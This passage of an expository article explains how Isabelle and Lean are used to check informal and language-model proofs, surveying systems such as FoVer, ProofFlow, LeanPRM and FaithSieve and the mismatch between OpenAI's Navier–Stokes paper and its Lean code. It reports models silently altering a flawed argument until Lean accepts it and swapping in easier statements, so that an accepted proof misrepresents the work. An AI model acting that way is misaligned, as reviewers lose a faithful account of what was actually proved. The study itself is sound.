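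Scripts written by language models are not always easy to read in this way. *AI and Isabelle* describes how Paulson used Anthropic's Claude to translate a proof of Feuerbach's theorem, a result about circles associated with a triangle, from another proof assistant. The proof grew from 214 lines to nearly 1,500, with many needless calculations, before he cut it to 900. He praises Sledgehammer for repairing and simplifying such proofs. This helps someone who wants the theorem proved, but each simplification can also take the formal proof further from the argument it came from.

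To test the informal argument itself, a grader has to preserve its claims in the formal proof. Each sentence of the original should become a `have` with the same content, and the grader should report the status of each `have` separately from that of the theorem.

### Gaps marked with sorry

In Isar, a writer who states a claim must either supply a method that proves it or write `sorry`, which the *Isabelle/Isar Quick Reference* (2015) defines as roughly the same as "by cheating". The writer cannot pass over a missing step by calling it trivial or citing standard arguments, as informal mathematics allows.

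The Isar version marks the missing step with `sorry`, which anyone can search for, while the phrase "which is at least 4" in the model's proof gives no sign that a step is missing. A mathematician can also use `sorry` to plan a proof by writing out the main claims, marking them all with `sorry`, checking that the theorem follows from them, and then proving them one at a time.

But checking the rest of a proof after a `sorry` shows only what follows if the assumed claim is true. The bound is true, so assuming it only leaves the proof unfinished. If the writer had instead put `sorry` after the false `identity`, the proof would assume that two expressions are equal when they actually differ by 2. Combining that assumption with the correct equation gives 2 = 0, from which every statement follows, including that a/b + b/a is at least 1,000. A script whose only flaw seems to be one assumed step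 can thus be worthless from that step on. Sledgehammer's outside provers sometimes detect contradictions among the available facts, as Blanchette mentions, but they can't be relied on to do so.

Isabelle has a separate command, `oops`, for abandoning a proof attempt. A proof that ends in `oops` produces no theorem, while one that ends in `sorry` produces a theorem that later proofs can use. *Theory Manual_Nits* (Blanchette, 2009), a file of test cases for Nitpick, uses `oops` after a lemma with a genuine counterexample. It uses `sorry` after several plausible lemmas for which Nitpick found no counterexample, because they may be true but the file does not prove them.

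### Build errors that are not mathematical errors

A language model's Isabelle proof can fail for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. In *IsabeLLM*, Jones and Knottenbelt (2026) describe a tool that has a model write an Isabelle proof, tries to build the file, runs Sledgehammer on the lines that fail and returns the remaining errors to the model. They used it to verify a simplified model of how Bitcoin's participants agree on a common record of transactions. The table lists their five classes of build error, and its last column adds to their description.

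| Build error | What has happened | What IsabeLLM does | Is it evidence that the claim is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` detected | The proof is incomplete | Uses the marker to find the part that needs work | No |
| Failed proof | A method did not prove its claim | Tries Sledgehammer, then asks the model again | Weak |
| Undefined fact or method | The model invented a name | Removes the name and rebuilds | No |
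| Syntax error | The text is not valid Isabelle | Tries to fix it, then returns it to the model | No |
| Timeout | A method ran too long | Checks the method's step with Sledgehammer | Very weak |

Among the errors Isabelle reports, only a failed proof looks like a mathematical rejection, and it doesn't show whether the claim is true. A proof of the false equation in the worked example would fail, but so would a proof of a true equation that used an unsuitable method.

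Citing an undefined fact in Isabelle is like inventing a citation, as happened in the First Proof solutions. A referee may need hours to find out that no paper contains the cited lemma, but Isabelle rejects an unknown name immediately. The lemma may still be true, and the proof may need it, so the next step is to look for it or prove it.

Jones and Knottenbelt tested the tool on 16 lemmas, with ten attempts at each and up to three rounds with the model per attempt. The original version succeeded in 76.3% of attempts, and the best new version in 94.4%. For the complex lemmas, the model's first output was rarely a complete proof, and the tool had to correct errors and call Sledgehammer. All 16 lemmas are provable, so counting each failed build as a mathematical error would have misjudged many of these attempts.

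Whether a tool can prove a true statement can depend heavily on its software. The original tool, which ran a 2022 version of Isabelle, failed in all ten attempts to prove a true lemma about the height of a branch in a tree. In their earlier work, Jones and Knottenbelt had found that the 2025 version of Sledgehammer could complete the proof when they ran it by hand. The new tool, which includes that version and other improvements, succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

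Some of the model's intermediate claims were false. In one case it tried to prove that a tree in a collection is strictly shorter than the tallest tree in the collection. Nitpick found a counterexample in which the collection contains only that tree, so its height equals the maximum. Models using the earlier version of the tool had repeatedly tried to prove false claims like this one. The new version gives the model Nitpick's counterexample so that the model can change the claim, not just the method.

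However, the tool's standard error message to the model begins "Your proof is incorrect", then gives the line and the error. For a timeout or an unsuitable method, that overstates what Isabelle has established. A better message would distinguish a refuted claim from an undecided one, though nobody seems to have measured how much this would help.

### Conventions that surprise newcomers

In Isabelle, dividing any real number by zero gives zero. The logic requires every function to return a value for every input, and zero is a convenient choice. This convention does not make false theorems provable, because the library's rule for cancelling x in expressions such as xy/x still requires x to be nonzero. The fallacy described earlier, which derives 2 = 1, would fail where it cancels a − b.

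The convention does affect the worked example. Without the assumptions that a and b are positive, the theorem is false in Isabelle at b = 0, because both fractions are then zero and 0 ≥ 2 is false. The model's false equation becomes true whenever a or b is zero, because both sides are then zero.

Subtraction of natural numbers also stops at zero, so 1 − 2 = 0. One claim in Blanchette's manual is that if n − 2 is even, then n is even. This is true for integers, but the manual states it for natural numbers, and Nitpick refutes it with n = 1. A mathematician who meant integers would have a correct informal proof and a false formal statement. It therefore helps to check which kind of number the formal statement uses before blaming the proof for a counterexample.

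A misspelled name can also change what a statement means, because Isabelle usually treats an unknown name in a formula as a variable that could stand for anything. Another example in the manual defines constants A, B and C but uses a lower-case c in a lemma, and Nitpick lists c among the variables. Citing an unknown fact in a proof, by contrast, produces an error.

### How Lean differs

Lean would reject the same false equation. Like Isabelle, it uses `sorry` for an assumed step, and its main mathematical library sets division by zero to zero. Words such as `have` and `show` in Lean come from Isar, although Paulson and colleagues note that their meaning is slightly different. The main difference is that Lean builds a proof object, a complete low-level derivation that its kernel checks and that a separate program can check again. Isabelle normally keeps only the theorem, so a sceptic has to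 trust its kernel or rerun the proof. Proof objects can be large, and Paulson asks in his slides who needs ones of 4 GB. For catching a bad step in a model's proof, the choice between Lean and Isabelle probably matters less than whether the person or program translating the proof keeps that step.

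## Experiments that check informal proofs formally

Translating every sentence of an informal proof by hand so that a proof assistant can check it would be tedious. Since 2022, researchers have used language models to translate the proofs, at first mostly into Isabelle and more recently into Lean. The hard parts of these experiments are choosing which claims to check and working out what a failure means, and the proof assistant itself is rarely the weak point.

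### From prose to formal claims and back

Suppose a proof reads: "n is divisible by 6, so it is divisible by 4, so it is even." The conclusion is true, and every multiple of 4 is even, but the first inference is invalid because 6 is not divisible by 4. A system that checks this proof formally must complete five stages and can miss the error at any of them.

| Stage | What the system does | How it can go wrong here |
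|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divides the proof into small claims | It keeps the sentence whole and checks only that multiples of 6 are even, which is true |
| Premises | Lists what each claim may rely on | It lets "n is even" rely directly on "n is divisible by 6", so the bad step no longer matters |
| Translation | States each claim formally | It adds an assumption, such as that n is divisible by 12, which makes the bad step true |
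| Checking | Tries to prove or refute each claim | It runs out of time and leaves the bad step undecided |
| Mapping back | Connects each result to a sentence | It blames the wrong sentence |

Each stage can also cause a sound step to be rejected. For example, if the translation leaves out an assumption the step needs, nobody can prove the formal claim, even though the original sentence was correct. Since a failed proof attempt does not refute a claim, some systems also try to prove its negation. In this example, n = 6 refutes the bad step.

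### Early experiments with Isabelle

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), the first well-known system of this kind, used informal proofs to guide an automatic prover, not to check whether the informal proofs were valid. A person or a model drafted an informal proof, a model turned it into an Isabelle outline with gaps between the main claims, and automatic tools such as Sledgehammer tried to fill the gaps. The outlines raised the share of competition problems that the prover solved from 20.9% to 39.3%. But the model could correct a mistake while writing the outline, so a finished formal proof did not show that the draft was valid.

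In *Don't Trust: Verify*, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) came closer to checking informal solutions. A model wrote many solutions to a problem with a numerical answer and translated them into Isabelle. A solution counted as verified if Isabelle could prove that its answer followed from the problem's conditions. The final answer was the most common one among the verified solutions. On a collection of grade-school word problems, this method beat an ordinary majority vote by more than 12%. It tolerates false alarms fairly well, because it can reject many correct solutions as long as some pass.

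*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FoVer, a method for checking proof steps one at a time in Isabelle, which normally stops at the first error. FoVer puts `sorry`, the marker for an assumed step, on every step except one and runs Isabelle, then repeats this for each step. Before these checks, it runs Isabelle with `sorry` on every step to filter out text that is not valid Isabelle. Each check takes about three seconds and needs no special hardware.

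Kamoi and colleagues used the results to train small models to recognize bad steps. The training data was 20,000 Isabelle steps from simple word problems and 20,000 steps of formal logic, which another program checked. After this training, Qwen 2.5 7B's average score for telling right steps from wrong ones in ordinary mathematical prose rose from 75.9 to 85.8, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

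A step can pass this test even when the translated problem is nonsense. In one published example about two people's ages, the formal problem sets Simon's age in 2010 equal to his current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005). Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero in Isabelle, so the bracket equals 2005 and Simon, who is currently 57, would have been 2,062 in 2010. FoVer labels the step that substitutes 57 into this formula as correct because it follows from the premises. It labels only the next step, which replaces the bracket with 83, as incorrect. Both labels are right about the formal text, but the more important mistake is in the translation.

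Testing steps separately also misses errors in how they fit together. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a proof that must derive A from the premises B, "B implies C" and "C implies A". It derives C, then assumes A, and concludes A. Each step passes separately, but the proof has assumed its conclusion. Checking the whole proof would expose this, because the final result would still depend on the assumption. Replacing the proof of a false step with `sorry` also allows later steps to rely on that step.

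### Keeping track of what each step uses

If each step can use all the earlier steps as premises, a prover can easily bypass a bad step. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) therefore first has a model draw up a graph of which conditions and earlier steps each step needs. It then writes each step as a separate Lean lemma with only those premises. In the divisibility example, the lemma "n is even" could use only "n is divisible by 4", so the prover could not use the fact about 6.

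The restriction matters even when the proof is correct. In one example, the third lemma was supposed to follow from the second, but a version of the system without the graph proved the third from the first, so the second was no longer needed. As in the earlier Isabelle example, the formal proof then does not test the original argument.

ProofFlow first uses a model to score how closely each formal lemma matches the original sentence, and it counts a score below 0.6 out of 1 as a translation error. If the prover can't prove a lemma that passes this check, ProofFlow tries to prove the lemma's negation. If that succeeds, it attributes the failure to an error in the original proof, and otherwise to the prover. A lemma that scores 0.7 could still differ from the original sentence in an important way, so refuting it doesn't conclusively show that the original proof is wrong.

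Cabral and colleagues tested the system on 184 undergraduate-level theorems with proofs, whose graphs had 8.4 nodes on average. They scored each formalization as

(1/n) Σ f_i · c_i · d_i,

summed over its n steps. Here f_i is the match between step i and its translation, c_i is 1 if the finished formal step passes Lean and 0 otherwise, and d_i is 1 if the step uses the right premises and 0 otherwise. ProofFlow scored 0.545. Translating the whole proof at once scored 0.123, and translating it one step at a time without the graph scored 0.072.

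Part of this lead comes from how the score is defined. ProofFlow enforces the graph, so d_i is automatically 1 for all its steps, while a model has to judge the premises that the other methods used. Even ProofFlow's 0.545 is far from 1, but the proofs come from a collection meant to test translation, so most of the lost points probably reflect failures to translate or prove sound steps. Treating every failed lemma as a mathematical error would produce many false alarms.

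### How many failed steps are really errors

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of false alarms. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, received a theorem and wrote a numbered proof in which each sentence came with the Lean code to carry it out, so no finished proof had to be translated. Nobody asked the model to make mistakes, and it never received Lean's response, so it could not repair the ones it made.

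Lean then checked the code. When a step failed, a second model call used the error message to classify the fault as one in the mathematics or only in the formal text. It could repair a syntax error once, as long as the mathematics stayed the same. The system labelled every step before the first failure as correct and every step from the failure onward as incorrect, so a step could be labelled incorrect just because it came after an error.

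The researchers started with about 17,800 theorem statements and kept 10,634 proofs, 6,370 of them correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 labelled steps. They sorted the first failures into ten classes. Six are mathematical:

- false algebraic identities
- invalid bounds in inequalities
- wrong examples or constructions
- errors about divisibility or remainders
- missing cases or conditions
- unjustified assumptions

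The other four concern the formalization. They are a theorem applied where its formal hypotheses don't hold, a rewrite in the wrong direction, an automatic tactic used on a goal it can't prove, and anything else.

Before settling on the final collection, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 audit the labels without seeing them. It disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct. Of 47 proofs labelled incorrect, it found no error in 20, or about 43%. Lean's acceptances were therefore much more reliable evidence than its rejections. A second audit looked at 30 failed steps from each of six classes:

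| Class of the first failure | Steps judged sound, out of 30 | Share of incorrect proofs before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in the wrong direction | 28 (93%) | 2.7% |
| Theorem misapplied | 26 (87%) | 9.2% |
| Other formalization failure | 26 (87%) | 9.5% |
| Automation misused | 23 (77%) | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 (43%) | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 (43%) | 11.3% |

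Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues responded by removing every proof whose first failure belonged to one of the four formalization classes, which was over a third of the incorrect proofs. This removed many false alarms, but not all. Unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds made up about half of the incorrect proofs that remained. If 43% of the steps marked as first failures in those two classes are sound, then at least a fifth of the remaining incorrect proofs have their first error marked in the wrong place or contain no error, even if every first failure marked in the other classes is a real error.

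That estimate is rough because the sample had only 30 steps, and the true rate of unjustified assumptions could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. The auditor was also a language model, from the same developer as the models that wrote the proofs, and it may have missed some errors.

One published example seems to have its label on the wrong step. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four have a product that is a perfect fourth power. The product of two of the numbers is a square if, for each prime, its exponents in the two numbers are both even or both odd. There are nine primes below 26, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of even and odd exponents. The fifth step of the proof is to set aside two numbers with the same pattern, which must exist while more than 512 numbers remain, and to repeat this, so that n numbers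 give at least (n − 512)/2 pairs.

This argument is sound, but Lean failed on the accompanying code, and the researchers classify the step as an unjustified assumption. The formal version appears to count pairs by the square root of their product, which can be the same for different pairs. For example, 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 both equal 36. The prose proof first makes this miscount in its sixth step. The first objections from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both to that step, so they probably locate the error more accurately than the Lean label.

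The researchers discarded any incorrect proof whose first failing step contained words acknowledging the fault, such as "unjustified" or "does not follow". This removed only 2.3% of the incorrect proofs written by the method described above.

The labels were meant to train a model that could grade ordinary prose without Lean. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled every step correctly in 48.2% of 200 test proofs before this training and in 74.7% afterwards. Training on a large set of human labels raised that share only to 60.3%. But the test labels came from the same process as the training labels, so they may contain the same kinds of false alarm. On human-graded olympiad proofs, the model averaged 66.4% accuracy across valid and invalid proofs, compared with 80.7% to 85.4% for four commercial models.

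The trained model is also less reliable than Lean. A version trained for longer accepted a proof containing a false algebraic identity, though Lean and all four commercial models had rejected the proof.

### Using formal evidence to find the first error

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Lean alongside a model grader rather than relying on Lean for every label. The system divides a proof into small steps and records the writer's assumptions, the results proved so far and what remains to be shown. A model gives each step a suspicion score, and the system focuses on the earliest suspicious step and up to six steps before it.

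For each step it selects, the system writes down exactly what the step must establish. For example, if the step splits the proof into cases, the system writes down that the cases cover every possibility. A simple calculator handles claims that contain only numbers, and a model translates the rest into Lean. The system then tries to prove a claim that looks right or refute one that looks wrong. If it can do neither within ten minutes, it records the result as inconclusive.

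A model also scores how faithfully each Lean statement expresses the original claim:

score = √(P × C) × H,

where P measures how well the assumptions match, C does the same for the conclusion, and H is an overall judgement. A statement with a perfect conclusion that preserves only half of the assumptions would score about √0.5, or 0.71. Some faults, such as proving the converse, disqualify a statement however well it does otherwise.

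The researchers tested FaithSieve on proofs written by GPT-4o, in which mathematics PhD students had marked the first error. The table compares FaithSieve, which used GPT-5.4 as its model, with GPT-5.4 just reading each proof once.

| | GPT-5.4 alone | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs: verdict and location both right | 72.3% | 81.4% |
| Valid olympiad proofs rejected, out of 153 | 33 | 14 |
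| Invalid olympiad proofs accepted, out of 197 | 8 | 8 |
| University proofs: verdict and location both right | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Valid university proofs rejected, out of 130 | 22 | 9 |
| Invalid university proofs accepted, out of 70 | 4 | 6 |

FaithSieve's verdicts improved because it rejected fewer valid proofs, not because it caught more invalid ones overall. If 43% of proofs are valid, as in the Open Proof Corpus, the olympiad rates imply that about 14% of the proofs GPT-5.4 rejects are valid, compared with 7% of those FaithSieve rejects. With either method, about 94% of the accepted proofs would be valid.

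Lean caused false alarms in one study and prevented them in the other because the two systems treat a failed proof attempt differently. LeanPRM must classify each failure as an error or not, while FaithSieve can leave it unresolved. A successful formal proof can also clear a step that the model had wrongly flagged as suspect.

To find out where the improvement came from, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system and ran it again on the olympiad proofs. These are the shares with both the verdict and the location right:

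| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole proof | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small steps, no formal checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Formal checks, but without the small steps | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Faithfulness check off or relaxed | 70.9% | 70.9% |

The formal checks account for most of GPT-5.4's gain. The much smaller Qwen model gained mainly from reading the proof in small steps, which requires no proof assistant. With GPT-5.4, the system did worse than a simple reading of the proof when it checked large steps formally or accepted badly translated claims, which gave it formal evidence about the wrong claim.

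The faithfulness check is unreliable. Two experts compared 135 formal statements with the claims they were meant to express. The check had accepted 105 of the 115 statements they judged faithful, but also 13 of the 20 they judged unfaithful, so about 11% of the statements it accepted were unfaithful. In a separate audit of 50 proofs, dividing the text into small steps preserved the original first error in only 43.

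In one of the published successes, a proof concluded from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 that a = 4/3, and Lean proved this conclusion false. The formal check did not cover the accompanying explanation, which wrongly gives the value of a as 4/5. Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives 30a = 48, so a is 8/5.

### Formalizing a complete paper proof

The systems above check fairly short arguments. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) formalized two full proofs of a new result, one by a person and one by a language model. The result concerns how Isabelle prints formulas. Each symbol has a type, such as "natural number", and printing every type would make formulas unreadable. But if Isabelle prints too few, it may read the formula back with a different meaning. An algorithm in Isabelle decides which types to print, but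 its designers had never stated or proved precisely what it guarantees.

A human expert wrote a paper proof that the algorithm keeps enough types and that none of them could be left out. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 separately wrote its own proof. A second agent then translated both proofs into Isabelle, and the researchers wrote none of the Isabelle code.

| | Human-written proof | Machine-written proof |
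|---|---|---|
| Effort to write it | About five days of work | $70, two hours of computing and a day of human review |
| Model cost of formalizing it | $139 | $140 |
| Length in Isabelle | 1,938 lines | 2,071 lines |

Formalization cost almost the same for both proofs, about seven cents a line. But the machine-written proof took more rounds of human review at this stage, and the dollar figures exclude the reviewers' time.

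The experiment gives little evidence that formalization exposes errors in machine-written proofs, because human reviewers had already found the main ones. The agent's first draft proved its theorems only in a special case, left out important definitions, and stated one theorem in a way that made it trivially true. In later rounds the agent also reviewed its own paper and simulated a peer review, which caught some problems, but human reviewers still found significant ones it had missed. The researchers thought the paper was ready to formalize only after four rounds of writing.

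Isabelle would probably not have caught some of these faults anyway, because it accepts any correct proof, even if the theorem covers only a special case or is trivially true. It was more useful for finding missing detail. While formalizing the machine-written paper, the second agent found that one proof by induction would work only for a stronger claim, which it supplied. The reviewers then had to compare the formal theorems with the paper, and found several that did not match.

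Textbook formalizations suggest that translation is also becoming cheap on a larger scale. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Josef Urban, 2026) describes using a language model in a loop with a proof checker to formalize James Munkres's topology textbook, for about $100 in subscription fees. Urban, Cezary Kaliszyk and others have since formalized the book's general topology in Isabelle. A flat subscription is hard to compare with a price per token, and cost per line is a poor measure of quality because agents often write needlessly long proofs. These projects started from proofs that generations of readers had checked. They show that models can translate a large body of sound mathematics, which is easier than deciding whether a new argument is sound.

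### The gap between informal and formal proving

A weak prover leaves many true steps unproved, so the value of formal checks depends on how good the prover is. In 2025, formal provers were far behind models that write informal proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two on PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems with formal statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing informal proofs, solved about four times as many problems as the best formal prover.

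That comparison went out of date within months. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5*, from December 2025, reported Lean proofs for 88% of PutnamBench, while Gemini's informal proofs had scored almost 83% on a smaller selection of the problems. The fourfold gap on these problems no longer exists, but the two systems had different amounts of computing time, so the results do not show that formal proving is now the stronger method.

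The evidence from research mathematics is less clear. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 all came with Lean proofs, but most of the results in its October release did not. A missing Lean proof could mean that the formalization failed, that Lean's library lacked the necessary definitions, or that OpenAI had not tried to formalize the result.

Better provers should reduce false alarms, because they can prove more of the true steps. But they are also better at proving the conclusion of a bad step in their own way, which hides the error. Limiting each claim to the premises the writer used, as ProofFlow does, will therefore become more important as provers improve.

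### False alarms, coverage and cost

A formal failure is best treated as a reason to reread the step, since many of the failed steps in the LeanPRM audit were judged sound. A formal refutation is much stronger evidence of an error, if someone has checked that the refuted statement matches the original sentence.

Formal checks also cover only part of a typical proof. FaithSieve selected 31.5% of the small steps in the olympiad proofs for closer examination, and the results for some of those were inconclusive. In a test on 25 invalid proofs, its selection included the first error in 23. The olympiad problems were all in algebra and number theory. Wang and colleagues expect geometry and combinatorics to be harder, because a translator first has to decide how to represent a diagram or a counting argument. Among university subjects, FaithSieve got both the verdict and the location right for all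 40 linear algebra proofs but only 18 of the 30 in convex analysis.

FaithSieve's extra checking used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, 137 times as many as a single reading. At the prices Kappelmann and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 4.6, that many tokens would cost between $0.62 and $3.12.

Using a similar number of tokens for more readings did not help. On 200 simpler reasoning problems, Qwen3.5-9B got 51.0% right by taking the most common of 241 verdicts and 61.0% right with FaithSieve, which used about as many tokens.

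At a few dollars per proof, formal checking is inexpensive for a mathematician who would otherwise spend days on the proof, but far too expensive for a developer who has to grade millions of training attempts. The LeanPRM researchers therefore used Lean only to create the training labels. Their grader is cheap to run, but its verdicts are predictions, and nobody has used Lean to check the proofs it accepts.

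## When a formally accepted proof still misleads

If a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid derivation, then the formal statement of any finished proof it accepts follows from the underlying definitions and axioms. Harrison explains in *Formal Proof* that designers of formal languages usually aim for a purely mechanical process that can verify a proof. This process does not check the formal statement against what the author meant or against any paper that presents the same result in prose.

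Readers often want to conclude more than that, and each stronger conclusion needs more evidence:

| Conclusion | What it needs besides acceptance |
|---|---|
| The formal statement follows from the standard axioms | A sound checker, and no `sorry` or extra axioms |
| The theorem that mathematicians had in mind is true | In addition, a formal statement and definitions with the intended meaning |
| The proof in the paper is valid | In addition, a formal proof that follows the paper's argument step by step |

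If the evidence is missing, the software can accept an argument that does not establish the intended claim.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Isabelle should accept both of these lemmas:

```
lemma "(n::nat) < 0 ⟹ prime (n^2 + n + 41)"
  by simp

definition is_prime :: "nat ⇒ bool" where "is_prime n ⟷ n ≥ 2"
lemma "∃p>n. is_prime p"
  unfolding is_prime_def by (rule exI[of _ "n + 2"]) simp
```

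The first lemma concludes that n² + n + 41 is prime, which is false for n = 40, but it assumes that n is a natural number below 0. No such number exists, so the lemma is vacuously true and would hold with any conclusion. The second lemma looks like Euclid's theorem that there is always a larger prime, but its definition of "prime" admits every number from 2 upwards, including 4, so the proof just picks n + 2. The kernel is right to accept both lemmas, because the mistakes are in the first lemma's hypothesis and the second's definition of "prime", not in the proofs.

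Contradictory hypotheses are harder to spot when they are far apart in a long file, as is a bad definition that may be in another file altogether.

A library's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement. An example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines m as the least natural number for which x + y = m has no solution in natural numbers, and then defines r as 1/(m + 1). No such m exists, because x = m and y = 0 is always a solution, so the original text doesn't define a number r either. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes m to be 0 and r to be 1, and it accepts a theorem about r.

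Bastounis and colleagues use a more general version of this example to prove that no program can always determine whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. This result concerns the worst case, so a program could still translate most papers faithfully. It could also leave "the least m" untranslated until it had a proof that some m exists.

Language models can also rewrite a question into an easier one without ever proving that the two are equivalent. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Derek Jones describes this as particularly insidious.

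The best-known figures on how often an accepted proof misleads come from one person's report, *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, March 2026). It describes running Aristotle, an automated Lean prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Lean accepted a proof without `sorry` for 97.6% of the problems (about 803), but only 67.3% of the formalizations (about 554) had the right meaning. So at least 249 of the accepted proofs, or 31%, did not prove the problem as set.

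One problem was to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any positive whole number in exactly one way, using both pans of a balance. To weigh an object of weight 5, for example, you put 1 and 3 beside it and 9 in the other pan. Aristotle proved that there is always a way but left out the claim that there is only one. For another problem, on counting the solutions of ax + by = n, it proved some helper lemmas but never stated the main theorem. igorrivin presents both as proofs of the wrong theorem, although the second is an unfinished formalization.

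These figures need some caution because igorrivin is promoting their own tool and doesn't explain who judged the meaning of the statements, or how. The tool scored 97.4% for correct meaning, compared with 85.2% for GPT-5.4, the best single model. The 97.4% is not comparable with Aristotle's 97.6%, which counts accepted proofs. igorrivin also doesn't say how many of the 823 problems the tool both stated correctly and proved. Even so, the main complaint seems fair. As igorrivin argues, a proof of the wrong theorem can be worse than a `sorry`, which at least marks the proof as incomplete.

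A much larger project had similar trouble. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who disputed this. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. These comments come from an online discussion, not a systematic audit. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly with other language models.

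Someone who knows the subject can catch these problems by reading the formal statement and every definition it depends on, which together are usually much shorter than the proof. Small tests also help. Trying to prove that `is_prime 4` is false would have exposed the bad definition, and looking for a single n that satisfies the first lemma's hypothesis would have revealed that there is none.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

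Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not be the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues begin with a small example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, this product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

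As in the earlier Isabelle example, the accepted proof hides the original error. Systems of this kind typically revise the formal proof until Lean accepts it. If the informal proof is invalid, Lean can never accept a faithful translation, so the system can succeed only by changing the argument.

The main case in the study is the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether a smooth flow can break down under the equations for fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that it can, with a formalization in Lean. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the company said that its agents reached the result after about 88 hours and that Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it in Lean. Scientific American reported that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness.

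Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and describe two places where they differ.

The first is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation that undoes a certain derivative, applied to functions of two variables that are periodic in both. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the result using the first m + 4 derivatives of the original function. The closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5, so its bound is weaker.

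The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up a series. Both arguments split the function into waves, labelled by pairs of whole numbers k. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of roughly 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives adds up to m more such factors. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like (1 + |k|)^−(m+4), so the terms left to add are of size

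(1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = (1 + |k|)^−3.

The Lean proof reuses a more general lemma that leaves an exponent of −4 but requires one more derivative. The sum over pairs of whole numbers is finite for any exponent below −2, so −3 is enough. The paper's stronger bound therefore looks correct, although the Lean theorem does not prove it.

The second difference is in equation (10.19), part of a proof that two solutions must have the same velocity. The equation bounds an effect of the difference between their pressures in a region of size R. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how rapidly that difference varies from place to place. Neither bound can easily replace the other. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact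 about the same operation and an inequality that brings in an extra derivative, so checking it would not have revealed whether the paper had misapplied the published theorem.

None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether its proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Hansen also thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reported that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy. OpenAI told reporters that its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but it would still mean that Lean has not checked the paper's proof, which is the one mathematicians are trying to learn from.

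The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. Astra described each of the two differences after about three minutes. However, the researchers had told it which lemma or equation to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show that a model would find such differences without such hints. It does suggest that a model could quickly list possible mismatches for people to check.

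Developers could also publish a table that matches every numbered result in the paper with its formal counterpart and notes any differences. Or they could translate the finished Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check the translation against both the Lean proof and the original argument. They are right if the aim is to validate the existing paper. But if OpenAI had replaced the paper with a description of the proof that Lean checked, a mistake in the description would matter less, because readers could look up the formal step.

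The formal statement seems to match an official version of the problem. In *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description of its Lean code, OpenAI says it proved that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, allows such a force in two of the four options in its problem statement. One is for fluid filling all of space and the other is for periodic flow, and OpenAI says it proved both. But most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work without an external force. He quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who says that "the most important problem is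 unsolved". Comparing the Lean code with the official problem would not have revealed this gap, because the official problem allows the force.

### The supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and keep applying one rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception.

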